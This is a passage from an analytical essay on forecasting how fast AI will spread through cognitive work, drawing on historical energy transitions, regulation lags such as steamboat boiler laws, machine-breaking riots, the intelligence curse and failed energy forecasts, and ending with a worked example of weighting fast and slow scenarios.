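| Growth at the start, in 2020 | 2% | 4.2% |
| Growth in 2040 | Little above 2% | 9.6% |
| Later | 2.5% in 2075 | Infinite income before 2060, unless some necessary tasks always need people |

In the private-business case, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the other case, income becomes infinite, which means the model no longer makes sense, since energy or materials would run short first. The model is more useful for estimating how long the acceleration takes. In a simple feedback formula without weak links, the explosion comes 23 years after the start. With weak links, it takes about 40 years, even though machines throughout the economy improve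 as fast as computers have.

*Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040. Jones's fastest scenario reaches 13% in the version that the post discusses, and the post forecasts earlier automation than Jones does.

Growth could also be faster because an economy can sometimes do without a weak link. Ironmasters learned to smelt with coal, so the supply of charcoal no longer limited how much iron they could make. A firm that cannot find enough people to inspect its buildings might design buildings that need less inspection. Such changes can take time, so an elasticity estimated from how firms respond within a few years could be too low for a forecast over several decades.

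The best historical evidence against an acceleration is that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, the internal combustion engine and computers all arrived in that time without changing the long-run rate. Conversable Economist suggests that the country may have needed these inventions to sustain that rate. But none of them could do most of the work that people do, so this record is a better guide to AI as a tool than to AI that replaces people across the economy. Jones stresses the delays but still thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will accelerate growth.

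Economists who agree about AI's abilities can make very different forecasts. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. That disagreement may persist even after another year of better models.

### What wages and productivity can reveal

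Bouscasse and colleagues used land rents to help determine whether land was still holding the economy back. Wages can be used the same way for labor. If output per worker accelerates and wages keep pace, people are still scarce and the economy still depends on them. If output and investment accelerate while wages lag behind for years, machines are probably replacing people in general, as coal replaced land. If AI takes over cognitive work but little else, pay for physical jobs should rise relative to office pay, as it does in Anthropic's scenarios.

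Labor's share of income is a less reliable sign. Jones and Tonetti report that in American private business it fell from 67% in 2000 to 58% in 2023, mostly before firms had generative AI. A forecaster who attributes a further fall to AI has to show that it is faster than before and larger in industries where AI does more of the work. The share could also fall because a few companies are earning unusually high profits, which would not mean that the economy needs fewer workers.

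Productivity statistics will also be slow to show how much AI affects growth. A contribution of 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year, as in the update above, is easy to miss among normal yearly swings. Even the computer boom of 1996 to 2001 raised growth in American output per hour to only 2.4% a year. Several consecutive years of growth well above that rate would be hard to reconcile with a small effect from AI, especially if the gains were largest in industries that use it heavily.

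GDP growth alone is weaker evidence, because building data centres adds to GDP before anyone uses them. Britain's railway boom had a similar effect. Between 1830 and 1850, railways added 0.16 percentage points a year to productivity growth, of which 0.14 came from capital investment and only 0.02 from improvements in how efficiently the railways ran. Between 1850 and 1870, those improvements added 0.14 points a year.

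## Allowing for law, regulation and organised interests

The estimates so far assume that people can use a machine as soon as it saves them money. Laws, courts and organised opponents sometimes prevent that, but some rules make a technology safe enough for cautious people to buy. To allow for these effects, a forecaster needs to know how quickly institutions reacted to earlier machines and whether this changed the pace of adoption.

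### How long governments took to act

The table gives dates for the response to six harms from coal, steam and oil. Official attention means an accident, inquiry or court case that brought the harm to the authorities' notice. An effective law means one that gave somebody real power to prevent the harm or make those responsible pay for it.

| Harm | Official attention | First national law | Effective law | Total wait |
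|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boiler explosions, United States | 1824 | 1838 | 1852 | 28 years |
| Child labor in mills, Britain | 1784 | 1802 | 1833 | 49 years |
| Deaths in mines, Britain | 1812 | 1842 | 1850 | 38 years |
| Coal smoke, Britain | 1819 | 1821 | 1956 | 137 years |
| Injuries at work, Britain | 1837 | 1880 | 1897 | 60 years |
| Road deaths, Britain | 1896 | 1903 | 1934 | 38 years |

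Most of these dates are debatable. Edward I tried to ban coal fires in London in 1307, so the wait for clean air could be counted as 500 years longer. The list also leaves out harms governments dealt with quickly and harms they never dealt with.

Steamboats are the best-documented case. In 1824 a boiler explosion on the *Aetna* killed 13 people in New York harbor, but Congress failed to pass a bill on boilers. Alabama required inspections in 1826, and five other states followed. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls these laws virtually ineffective because each covered only travel within its own state. Congress passed the first federal law in 1838, a few months after an explosion near Cincinnati killed 151 people.

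In that law, the U.S. Congress barred anyone with an interest in making steam engines from inspecting them. But inspectors' only income was the $5 that boat owners paid them for each visit. The law also gave no criteria for passing a boiler, and inspections were often perfunctory or fraudulent, according to *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994). Congress tried again in 1852, after seven explosions had killed more than 700 people in eight months (*Steamboat Act of 1852*). This time the government paid the inspectors. They had to test every boiler each year with water at one and a half times the boiler's working pressure, and they could license engineers and pilots.

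Langlois and colleagues compared the number of explosions on western rivers with the distance that passengers and crew travelled. Their yearly figures average out as follows:

| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles |
|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 44 |
| 1848–52 | 8 |
| 1853–60 | 2.3 |

Steamboat travel became five times safer before any effective law existed. Builders made better boilers, and a new pump kept them filled with water while the boat stood at the dock. The 1838 act had no detectable effect. After 1852, explosions fell well below the earlier trend, which would have led to about 6.4 per billion person-miles in 1853–60. That comparison extends the earlier trend by eight years, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

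Britain's first factory law, in 1802, relied on unpaid local visitors to enforce it, and Parliament did not create paid inspectors until 1833. The Mines Act of 1842 removed women, girls and young boys from underground work but did little about explosions, and safety inspectors did not go down the pits until after 1850. An 1837 court case over a butcher's injured servant led judges to rule that workers accepted the risk of one another's mistakes. An 1880 law let some injured workers sue, and in 1897 Parliament made employers in dangerous trades compensate injured workers regardless of who was at fault.

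Smoke took longest to control because most of it came from homes. Victorian laws targeted furnaces and did not cover household fires. London's smog of December 1952 killed about 4,000 people, by an estimate at the time, and the Clean Air Act of 1956 let councils control smoke from houses too. By then households could switch to gas, electricity or smokeless fuel, which made the law much easier to enforce than it would have been in 1850.

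In four of the six cases, getting from the first law to an effective one took at least as long as getting the first law. A forecaster who assumes that a law works as soon as it passes can therefore be decades too early.

### Rules that slowed adoption and rules that did not

Passenger traffic on the western rivers grew by 39% in the five years after the 1852 act, compared with 55% in the five years before. Railways were reaching many of the same towns, and they are a more likely cause of the slowdown than inspection. Western boat owners had asked for inspection at public expense. These figures do not show whether safer boilers attracted additional passengers, but the act clearly did not stop people from using steamboats.

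British motor traffic grew even faster under weak rules. The Motor Car Act of 1903 required drivers to have a licence but not to pass a test. The number of cars rose from about 8,000 in 1904 to about 1.5 million in the mid-1930s, when road accidents were killing about 7,000 people a year. Parliament did not introduce the driving test and a 30-mile-an-hour limit in towns until 1934, long after the car had become common.

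The Locomotive Act of 1865 limited steam vehicles on British roads to 4 miles an hour, or 2 in towns, and required somebody to walk ahead with a red flag. Unlike the 1852 test, which let steamboats with good boilers go on working as before, the act made even safe road vehicles too slow to be useful. Parliament freed light vehicles from these limits in 1896. Benz patented his car only in 1886, so the act can have delayed the car in Britain by at most about ten years.

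Some rules help buyers by making losses predictable. The 1897 law on workplace injuries replaced the risk of a lawsuit with a cost that employers could insure against. Compulsory insurance for British drivers, introduced in 1930, did something similar for road accidents. Such rules raise the average cost of using a machine, but a cautious firm may prefer a known premium to a small chance of a ruinous loss.

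### Machine-breaking

Workers who expect no help from the law may attack the machines. The largest wave of unrest in English history, the "Captain Swing" riots of 1830–32, included more than 3,000 incidents, from arson to attacks on officials. In the second half of 1830, rioters attacked 514 threshing machines. Threshing, or beating grain loose from its husks, had provided up to half of a farm laborer's winter income. A horse-driven machine let each worker thresh about five times as much.

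*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) used newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to locate threshing machines. Riots broke out in 26% of parishes with a known machine and in 14% of the others. Farmers might have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble, so the paper also used differences in soil. Early machines could profitably thresh only wheat, and the soil affected how much wheat a parish grew. Parishes with more heavy clay had fewer machines and fewer riots.

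Each recorded machine led to about six more incidents by this method, but fewer than 0.4 by the simple comparison. The higher figure is hard to take literally, since the average parish had only 0.3 incidents. Newspapers and surveys probably missed most machines, so each recorded one probably stands for several. The evidence that machines caused riots is much stronger than any estimate of how many riots they caused.

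There was also less rioting near manufacturing towns, where laborers could find other work. Machines led to more rioting where landowners had enclosed the common land, which left laborers with little to live on besides wages. Forecasts of resistance to AI should therefore consider both how many workers lose their jobs and what else those workers can do where they live.

The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, but the riots may still have delayed the spread of new technology. The abstract of an earlier version, also titled *Rage Against the Machines*, reports that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the affected areas. The abstract of the 2020 version omits this finding, so the finding is weak support for adding decades to a forecast. It also covers only those areas, and farmers elsewhere could keep buying machines.

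### Declining industries

Owners of an old technology can also resist, usually with more money and better access to politicians. Fouquet calls the reaction of declining industries a crucial factor that can delay an energy transition. He adds that governments have occasionally sped up a transition by creating the right institutions.

Electric light in Britain met political and commercial resistance. The Electric Lighting Act of 1882 let a town buy out its electricity company after 21 years, on terms that frightened investors, and many towns owned gasworks that stood to lose customers. Parliament extended the period to 42 years in 1888. Meanwhile, the gas industry made gaslight better and cheaper by adopting the incandescent mantle, a mesh that glows brightly in a flame. The law therefore explains only part of the delay, because gas was also often the better buy.

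Law firms, universities and software companies could respond to AI in the same two ways. They could lobby for rules that reserve work for people, or they could compete by improving their service or cutting their prices. Both responses slow adoption, but lobbying makes customers pay more, while competing benefits them. A forecaster can tell the two apart by checking whether the price of the human service is falling.

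### Miners, oil workers and the power to strike

Workers can also resist by striking. Mitchell (2009) argues in *Carbon democracy* that coal made strikes unusually effective. Energy from wood and fodder had come from almost everywhere, but coal came from a few mining districts and travelled through a few railways, canals and docks. Workers at those points could halt a country's factories and trains by striking together. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners struck about three times as often as the average for major industries. Mitchell thinks the fear of such strikes helped persuade industrialists and politicians to accept welfare programmes and votes for all.

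Producing energy from oil took fewer workers than producing the same amount from coal, and they worked above ground, where managers could watch them. Pipelines replaced railways, and if a strike closed one oilfield, tankers could load at another. Mitchell reports that American planners used Marshall Plan money to move western Europe from coal to oil, partly to weaken the coal miners there.

Fressoz rejects this account. He argues that the world never switched from coal to oil, so a switch cannot have weakened labor, according to Pirani's (2025) review of his book. Drilling rigs, pipelines and cars need steel, and steelmakers burn coal. But world totals are weak evidence about labor's power within one country. Jacobin's *Another Energy Transition Is Possible* (2026) attributes much of the recent growth in energy use to industrialization in Asia, and coal burned in China does not help British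 miners stop British factories.

British strikes are harder to explain with Mitchell's argument. The miners lost in 1926, when the country ran on coal, but won in 1972 and 1974, when oil supplied about as much of its energy as coal did. Mitchell himself describes how oil workers could find weak points too. In 1948, strikers in Iraq shut a vital pumping station for two weeks, until the company surrounded it with machine guns and cut off their food. Control of a fuel gave workers a chance to win, but the outcome also depended on fuel stocks, allies and how much force the authorities would use.

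In this respect computing is more like oil than coal. Few people work in a data centre, and a company can send its requests to another one if the first closes. Office workers whose tasks AI can do also lose much of their power to halt their employer's business. Contracts can still slow adoption where workers are hard to replace. American dockworkers won limits on port automation in a 2025 contract, after a three-day strike the previous autumn. Hollywood's writers, whose strike did not hold up perishable goods, stayed out for 148 days in 2023 before winning limits on AI along with their other demands.

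Opposition may slow AI most easily by blocking the construction of data centres. Resources, the magazine of Resources for the Future, cites a report that local opposition has halted or delayed about $156 billion of potential investment in American data centres. More than a dozen states have recently considered moratoria on building them. Developers can move some projects elsewhere, so forecasters of computing capacity should not count the full $156 billion as lost.

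### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extend the argument from strikers to citizens, starting with states that live on oil or minerals. Most governments benefit when their people are educated and productive, because they can tax what those people produce. Governments with enough oil income need their people less, and some neglect them. Drago and Laine expect AI that replaces most labor to have the same effect on governments and companies everywhere, and they call this effect the intelligence curse.

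They suggest watching where states get their money. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. They argue that the resource curse is taking hold when AI companies provide a share of revenue similar to oil's in those two countries. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) likewise expect states funded mainly by taxes on AI profits to have little incentive to represent their citizens.

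Outcomes in oil states vary more than the word "curse" suggests. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person each year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and the same autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Norway, which also has a large oil income, is a prosperous democracy.

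Researchers also dispute whether oil harms democracy at all. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2008) followed countries over time and found no link between dependence on oil and lower levels of democracy. The version published in 2011 argues that earlier studies had mistaken lasting differences between countries for effects of their resources. *The big oil change* (2014) re-examined the data and found that the absence of a link might hold for the years before the 1970s, but that oil has clearly hindered democratic transitions since about 1980. It attributes the change to governments in developing countries capturing the income from their oil during the 1970s.

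Earlier institutions also seem to matter. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries and found evidence of a curse when they did not account for institutions that already promoted democracy. Guyana recently became a large oil producer, but Swenson and Schmoll find in *Ballots over Barrels* that oil has not transformed its politics as the theory predicts.

These findings make the intelligence curse more plausible in states with weak institutions whose leaders control AI income directly. They give less reason to expect it in established democracies. Drago and Laine could reply that oil runs out, and that even the richest oil state still needs human soldiers and officials, whom AI might replace. If it did, it would remove a restraint on rulers that was present in all of these countries, so the oil record could not show what happens without that restraint.

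Norway and Alaska pay part of their oil income into permanent public funds, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have called for a similar fund for AI profits, according to Resources. Such a fund could replace some lost wages, but it would not restore the bargaining power people had when their labor was needed, so citizens would have to rely on their votes to protect the fund.

### Rules on AI in 2025 and 2026

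Excluding smoke, the first table shows waits of 28 to 60 years between a harm coming to official attention and an effective law. At that pace, an effective law against an AI harm that came to official attention in 2026 would arrive between 2054 and 2086. Most current measures of AI use are on course to pass their halfway points before then. Governments have so far moved faster than this historical pace, at least on paper.

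In January 2021 the Dutch government resigned because tax officials, using an algorithm to help pick out suspects, had wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024. The act's duties for high-risk systems cover software that ranks job applicants, assesses creditworthiness or marks exams, and most were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. The first of these postponed duties will therefore start about seven years after the Dutch government resigned, and the authorities will still have to enforce them.

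In the United States, six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, under a voluntary accord signed with the president in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). As under the 1838 steamboat act, the companies pay their own inspectors, who could start work before the standards exist. Because the gap is only a month this time, it matters less than who pays and what happens to a company that fails an audit.

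Regulators can act within days when a company already needs their permission. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure. Waymo had found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Steamboats, too, were probably safer than stagecoaches, but Langlois and colleagues quote the historian Louis Hunter's view that legislators responded more to the shock of individual disasters than to relative risks. Forecasters should therefore expect some limits on AI that its average safety record would not justify.

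The rules most likely to limit AI's use in cognitive work are those that already reserve tasks for licensed people. States can extend these rules quickly. In August 2025, Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy but let licensed therapists use it for administrative work. Existing liability law also applies to AI. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a fare. A revised EU directive, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product whose maker can be liable for defects.

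Other laws speed up replacement. Kulveit and colleagues point out that employers of people must comply with minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions, while AI has few equivalent costs. These rules make AI cheaper by comparison, even if no government passes a law in its favour.

### How to enter rules in a forecast

Each kind of rule changes a different part of the calculation:

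| Rule | Cognitive work affected | What to change in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for high-risk AI | Hiring, lending, marking exams | Add checking and paperwork costs from the new dates |
| US accord | None directly | Allow for later releases of some models |
| California's freeway ban | Little, since driving is mainly physical work | Leave it out of the cognitive total |
| Illinois therapy ban | Therapy | Set the ceiling near zero in that state while the ban lasts |
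| Liability for errors | Advice, claims, diagnosis | Raise the cost of a missed error |

In the earlier example, a task cost $50 when a person did it and $25.50 with AI, including 15 minutes of checking. If a law required a professional to review every result for 30 minutes at the same hourly pay, the AI route would cost $38 and firms would still adopt it. A 45-minute review would raise the cost to $50.50 and eliminate the saving. A 10% tax on the $3 AI run would add only 30 cents, so required review time can slow adoption far more than such a tax.

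A rule can also make AI cheaper to use. In the same example, missed errors in one result out of a hundred added $20 to the average cost of a task. An inspection scheme that halved these errors would save $10 a task, so it would encourage adoption as long as it cost less than that.

Bans and licensing rules limit how much cognitive work AI can do. If they reserve 15% of cognitive hours for people, AI cannot do more than 85% until the law changes, however cheap it becomes. A forecaster should model one case where the rule is kept and one where it is repealed, and give each a probability. If a rule has only been proposed, the forecast should apply it from the expected date of enforcement and include some chance that it is never enforced.

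## Checking the method against past energy forecasts

Every step so far assumes that past transitions are a guide to later ones. Energy forecasters have worked on that assumption since at least 1865, and many of their target dates have passed. Four of their forecasts went wrong in different ways, and some of the same errors already appear in AI forecasts.

### Jevons and the limits of British coal

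In *The Coal Question*, Jevons measured how fast British coal use had grown between two busy years, 1854 and 1861, and settled on a rate of 3.5% a year. At that rate, annual use would rise from 83.6 million tons in 1861 to 467 million in 1911 and 2,607 million in 1961. Total use from 1861 to 1970 would be about 100 billion tons, more than the 83 billion that the geologist Edward Hull estimated Britain had within 4,000 feet of the surface. Jevons concluded that growth had to slow within a century, and that expensive fuel would then end Britain's industrial lead.

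According to the economist John Kay, British coal use peaked at about 300 million tonnes in 1913 and had fallen to 200 million by 1961, less than a tenth of the table's figure for that year. But Jevons had drawn up the table to show that such growth was impossible. A. W. Flux, who edited the 1906 edition, complained that two royal commissions had mistaken it for a forecast. Jevons did guess that if growth stopped within half a century, coal use would by then probably be three or four times as high as when he wrote, or 250 to 335 million tons. The 1913 peak falls within that range.

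Jevons was wrong about the cause of the slowdown and what would follow. Growth fell to 2.6% a year within two decades, long before the coal ran short. Flux argued that coal use had risen faster while the economy was installing steam engines than it did once they were in place. Resilience's *Jevons' coal question* adds that Jevons did not foresee how efficiently Britain would learn to use energy, or the large-scale arrival of petroleum. One of his critics, R. Price-Williams, instead projected a steadily falling growth rate, but growth then picked up again.

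People now make similar calculations about AI's use of electricity. If the present growth rate would soon require more power than any country could generate, growth will have to slow. But the calculation can't show when it will slow, or whether the cause will be better chips or a shortage of customers.

### Fuel shares that left their curves

In *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, Marchetti and Nakicenovic (1979) treated fuels as technologies competing for a market. In their model, each fuel's share rises along a logistic curve, levels off as newer fuels compete with it, and declines along another logistic curve. They fitted the model to about 300 examples and found that a new fuel took about 100 years to go from 1% to 50% of the world market. The pattern was so regular that they wrote of a system with "a schedule, a will, and a clock".

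They also tested the method by projecting 50 years ahead using only data from 1900 to 1920. The worst error, for natural gas, was about 7 percentage points, despite a depression and a world war. Few AI forecasters could show a test as good. In *Toward a New Energy History*, Gross and Needham describe how charts built on similar assumptions informed policy in the 1970s, including President Carter's 1977 energy plan.

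Devezas, LePoire and colleagues (2008), in *Energy scenarios*, compared the projected shares with the actual ones at the end of the century:

| Fuel | Projected share of world energy | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Oil | 25% | About 37% |
| Natural gas | 52% | About 25% |
| Coal | 10% | About 25% |

By 2008 coal had risen to 29%, according to Smil. The projections for single countries could be further off. Marchetti and Nakicenovic projected that oil would virtually disappear as an energy source in West Germany by 2000, but it was still Germany's largest source that year.

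They had dismissed the 1973 oil shock because earlier price changes had not altered the curves. This time, however, governments and firms responded by saving energy, nuclear construction slowed, and coal recovered. From the mid-1980s, each energy source's market share hardly changed. The method's successful test had covered 50 years without a comparable disruption to the whole market.

Devezas and colleagues restored much of the regularity by counting energy saved through efficiency as if it were another fuel. Nobody using the method in 1979 had included it, though it may be a sensible way to describe what happened. The results also depend on the dates chosen. Modis (2024) fitted the same kind of model to data since 1965 and found a very different pattern from the previous century's, with coal and oil together losing share to gas and renewables.

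One of the 1979 numbers did turn out about right. Marchetti and Nakicenovic had too little data to fit a curve for nuclear power, so they assumed it would have a 6% share in 2000, deliberately lower than official building plans implied.

### The nuclear plants that nobody built

In 1975 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) forecast that world nuclear capacity in 2000 would most likely be 3,600 gigawatts (GW), and at most 5,300 GW (Goodman and Krymm, *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*). American officials had given a minimum of 2,450 GW. Actual capacity was about 360 GW at the end of 2002, according to Bodanski (2004). The IAEA's central forecast was ten times that, and even the American minimum was nearly seven times that.

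The forecast allowed for growth to slow from its early pace. It required nuclear capacity to grow by about 16% a year from 1975 to 2000, whereas the IAEA later reported that nuclear generation grew by 24% a year during the 1970s. Capacity actually grew by about 5% a year over the forecast period.

Goodman and Krymm started from national plans and expert estimates, and the economics seemed to support them. After the oil shock, nuclear fuel cost about a quarter as much per kilowatt-hour as oil, so a reactor's fuel savings would cover its extra building cost within three or four years. They also listed obstacles, including finance, licensing and public opposition, and admitted that they could not quantify several of them. Their own table showed how unstable such forecasts were. Estimates of American nuclear capacity in 1980 rose from 40 GW in a 1962 forecast to 150 GW in a 1970 forecast, then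 fell to 102 GW in a 1974 forecast.

Planners also expected people to use much more electricity than they did. Global Chance, a French group critical of nuclear power, notes that the 1973 report behind France's reactor programme overestimated the country's electricity demand in 2000 by 75%. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences found that a set of American models from the early 1970s all greatly overestimated energy use in 2000. The one forecast that came close was meant to show that a future powered by renewables was possible rather than to predict what was likely.

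### Solar power and the cost curve

Official forecasters made the opposite mistake with solar power. The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes a yearly outlook that governments and companies rely on. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* discusses a chart by Auke Hoekstra that compares one of the IEA's main scenarios with actual installations. Each outlook projected that installations would stay roughly at their latest level, but they kept growing. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer report in pv magazine that outlooks from 1993 to 2022 were largely accurate on total energy demand but far too low on solar.

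The IEA's scenarios show where given policies would lead and are not meant as predictions, though many readers use them that way. Its short-range forecasts can be good. In October 2025 it expected nearly 600 GW of new solar that year (pv magazine USA, *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth*, 2025), and the world added 605 GW, 12% more than in 2024 (pv magazine USA, *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025*, 2026). Yet the agency's current-policies scenario has additions averaging 540 GW a year to 2035, according to pv magazine. Projecting flat additions looks like the agency's old mistake, but growth has slowed, and the projection may be more accurate this time.

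Forecasts based on cost curves did better. Under Wright's law, a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units made doubles. If the percentage is 20%, ten doublings bring the cost down to 11% of its starting level. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) used a version that also estimates the margin of error. Researchers had earlier tested the method on 50 technologies by repeatedly picking a past date and forecasting up to 20 years ahead, using only the cost data available at that date. Across some 6,000 forecasts, the errors were about as large as predicted.

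Way and colleagues also collected 2,905 projections of solar costs from the large models that inform climate policy. On average, the projected cost of building a solar plant fell by 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, and no projection had it falling by as much as 6%. The actual cost fell by 15% a year, or about 80% over the decade, compared with the 23% implied by the average projection. Many modellers had set a minimum for solar costs, and actual costs repeatedly fell below it.

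The method has two limits that matter for AI. Way and colleagues gave it the number of solar panels people later installed, so their test shows that it can predict cost for a given amount of production, but not that it can predict how much people will buy. It also predicts falling costs only for technologies whose costs have already been falling. Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries have become cheaper by roughly 10% a year for decades. Coal, oil and gas cost about what they did 140 years ago, after inflation, and nuclear power has become more expensive.

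Since 2022 the record has been mixed. *Renewable power generation costs 2025*, from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), finds that the average cost of solar electricity stayed at $44 per megawatt-hour in 2025. Battery storage, however, now costs 93% less than in 2010, according to pv magazine's *Firm solar and storage costs fall to $54/MWh, says IRENA* (2026). Smil expected renewables to spread slowly, but he had acknowledged in Scientific American that cheap storage could speed their spread.

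Reasonable comparison cases can give very different forecasts, as a 2016 dispute over solar power shows. Carbon Commentary's *The time needed for Energy Transitions* attributes to Smil the view that a new energy source can grow by at most about 9% a year over the long term. It notes that solar had been growing by 40% a year and could supply half the world's energy in about 16 years at that rate. From 2016 to 2025, growth of 9% a year would have doubled solar output, and 40% would have multiplied it by 20. Output grew between eight- and ninefold, or about 27% a year, which is a little closer to the faster rate but well below it.

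### What AI has in common with solar panels and reactors

Experts are sometimes too cautious, as they were with solar, but official forecasts for nuclear power were ten times too high. In both cases, forecasters stayed close to the policies and plans of the day. Governments in 1975 planned to build many reactors, and for years few planned to install much solar.

The technologies also differed. Factories make solar panels by the million, so manufacturers get frequent chances to improve them, and a buyer can start with one. A nuclear reactor is a huge project that takes years and needs a site, a licence and public consent.

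AI has parts of both kinds. Factories make chips in large numbers, and Way and colleagues' figures show transistors improving by 40% to 50% a year. A company can copy a finished model at almost no cost. Cost trends are therefore a reasonable way to forecast the price of running a model of a given ability. They are much less useful for forecasting how much work firms will hand over, because running the AI can be the smallest cost, as it was in the earlier example of a $50 task.

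Data centres and power lines are more like reactors. A forecaster who adds up announced projects is using the IAEA's 1975 method and should expect some to be cancelled. Reorganizing a firm is also a one-off project with its own local obstacles, and nobody has shown that it gets cheaper at a steady rate.

### AI forecasts that have come due

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them at reading scans within five years, or perhaps ten. He based this conclusion about a whole occupation on a forecast about one of its tasks. AI now reads some kinds of scan very well, but American training programmes offered a record number of radiology places in 2025.

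In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. American employment grew by more than a tenth over the next ten years. Frey and Osborne had estimated which jobs computers could technically take over and did not predict how many would be lost, but their figure, like Jevons's table, became famous as a forecast.

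Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That October, he said this was true within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. It was not true of the software industry as a whole, so whether the forecast was right depends on whose code one counts.

Other forecasts now look too low, including Acemoglu's 2024 estimate of AI's effect on productivity growth and the estimate of how much visual work was worth automating, both discussed earlier. Both treated AI's abilities or costs as more or less fixed, as the solar projections did for solar power. Hinton's error was closer to that of the nuclear planners, who had a working machine but underestimated everything else it needed.

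### What forecasters and executives expect

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts how much of Americans' working time generative AI would assist in 2030. The median answer was 18%. In the surveys described earlier, the share was 6.3% in spring 2026, with a transition time of about 17 years. Extending that curve gives 16% in mid-2030 and 18% at the end of the year. The typical expert therefore predicted roughly what the trend since 2024 would produce without any acceleration from better models.

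Executives surveyed by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues expected AI to have small effects over three years, raising productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% and cutting employment by 0.7%. Employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about the effects of very capable AI, so asking more experts when it will arrive would not narrow the range of forecasts much.

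These surveys resemble the IEA's outlooks. They are probably good guides to the next year or two, because most of what will happen by then is already under way. For 2035, they deserve some weight but should not set the limits of the forecast range. The IAEA's most likely figure and its maximum both missed by a wide margin, because the maximum was based only on the same nuclear programmes going faster.

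### Weighting a 12-year and a 50-year case

A forecaster can get a wider and more honest range by using comparison cases that differ in kind. Suppose AI now does 2% of some type of cognitive work by itself and could eventually do all of it. If this is like replacing steam locomotives, the transition time is 12 years. If it is more like building the American railway network, it is about 50. The forecaster thinks the slow case somewhat likelier and gives it a weight of 60%:

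| | 12-year case | 50-year case | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 40% | 60% | |
| Share after 2 years | 4.1% | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| Share after 10 years | 44% | 5% | 21% |
| Years until AI does half | 11 | 44 | |

The average of 21% is useful for budgeting, but anyone planning a training programme needs to know that the forecast is either about 5% or about 44%, depending on the case. Writing down the weights lets readers who disagree with them use their own.

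The forecaster should decide in advance what evidence would change the weights. Here, a survey after two years could help, with 3.3% as the dividing line. Surveys are imprecise, so suppose the result would come out above the line 75% of the time in the fast case and 10% of the time in the slow one. If it does, the new weight on the fast case is

(0.40 × 0.75) / (0.40 × 0.75 + 0.60 × 0.10) = 83%

and the average forecast for year ten rises from 21% to 38%. If the result is below the line, the weight on the fast case drops to 16% and the forecast to 11%. One survey can't settle the matter, but it moves the forecast a long way.

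Other signals can supplement the share itself:

- For the fast case, look for human hours in an occupation levelling off while its output keeps growing. RMI's *Peaking*, by a group that promotes clean energy, reports that British demand for gas lighting peaked in 1907, stayed on a plateau until 1920 and then fell by 80% in two decades. The group chose examples in which the old technology lost, so a plateau alone is weak evidence.
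- For the slow case, look for firms that have used capable AI for years but still have people check every result.
- Nuclear power suggests adding a third case, in which AI spreads fast and then stalls at a low share. Rising costs per accepted task and a run of cancelled data centres would point that way.

The stall scenario might start with a weight of 10%, taken equally from the other two scenarios. If it assumed that AI's share stopped at 6%, the average forecast for year ten would fall from 21% to about 19%. That is a small change, but including the stall gives the forecaster a reason to watch for cancelled projects, which the IAEA's 1975 figures did not allow for.
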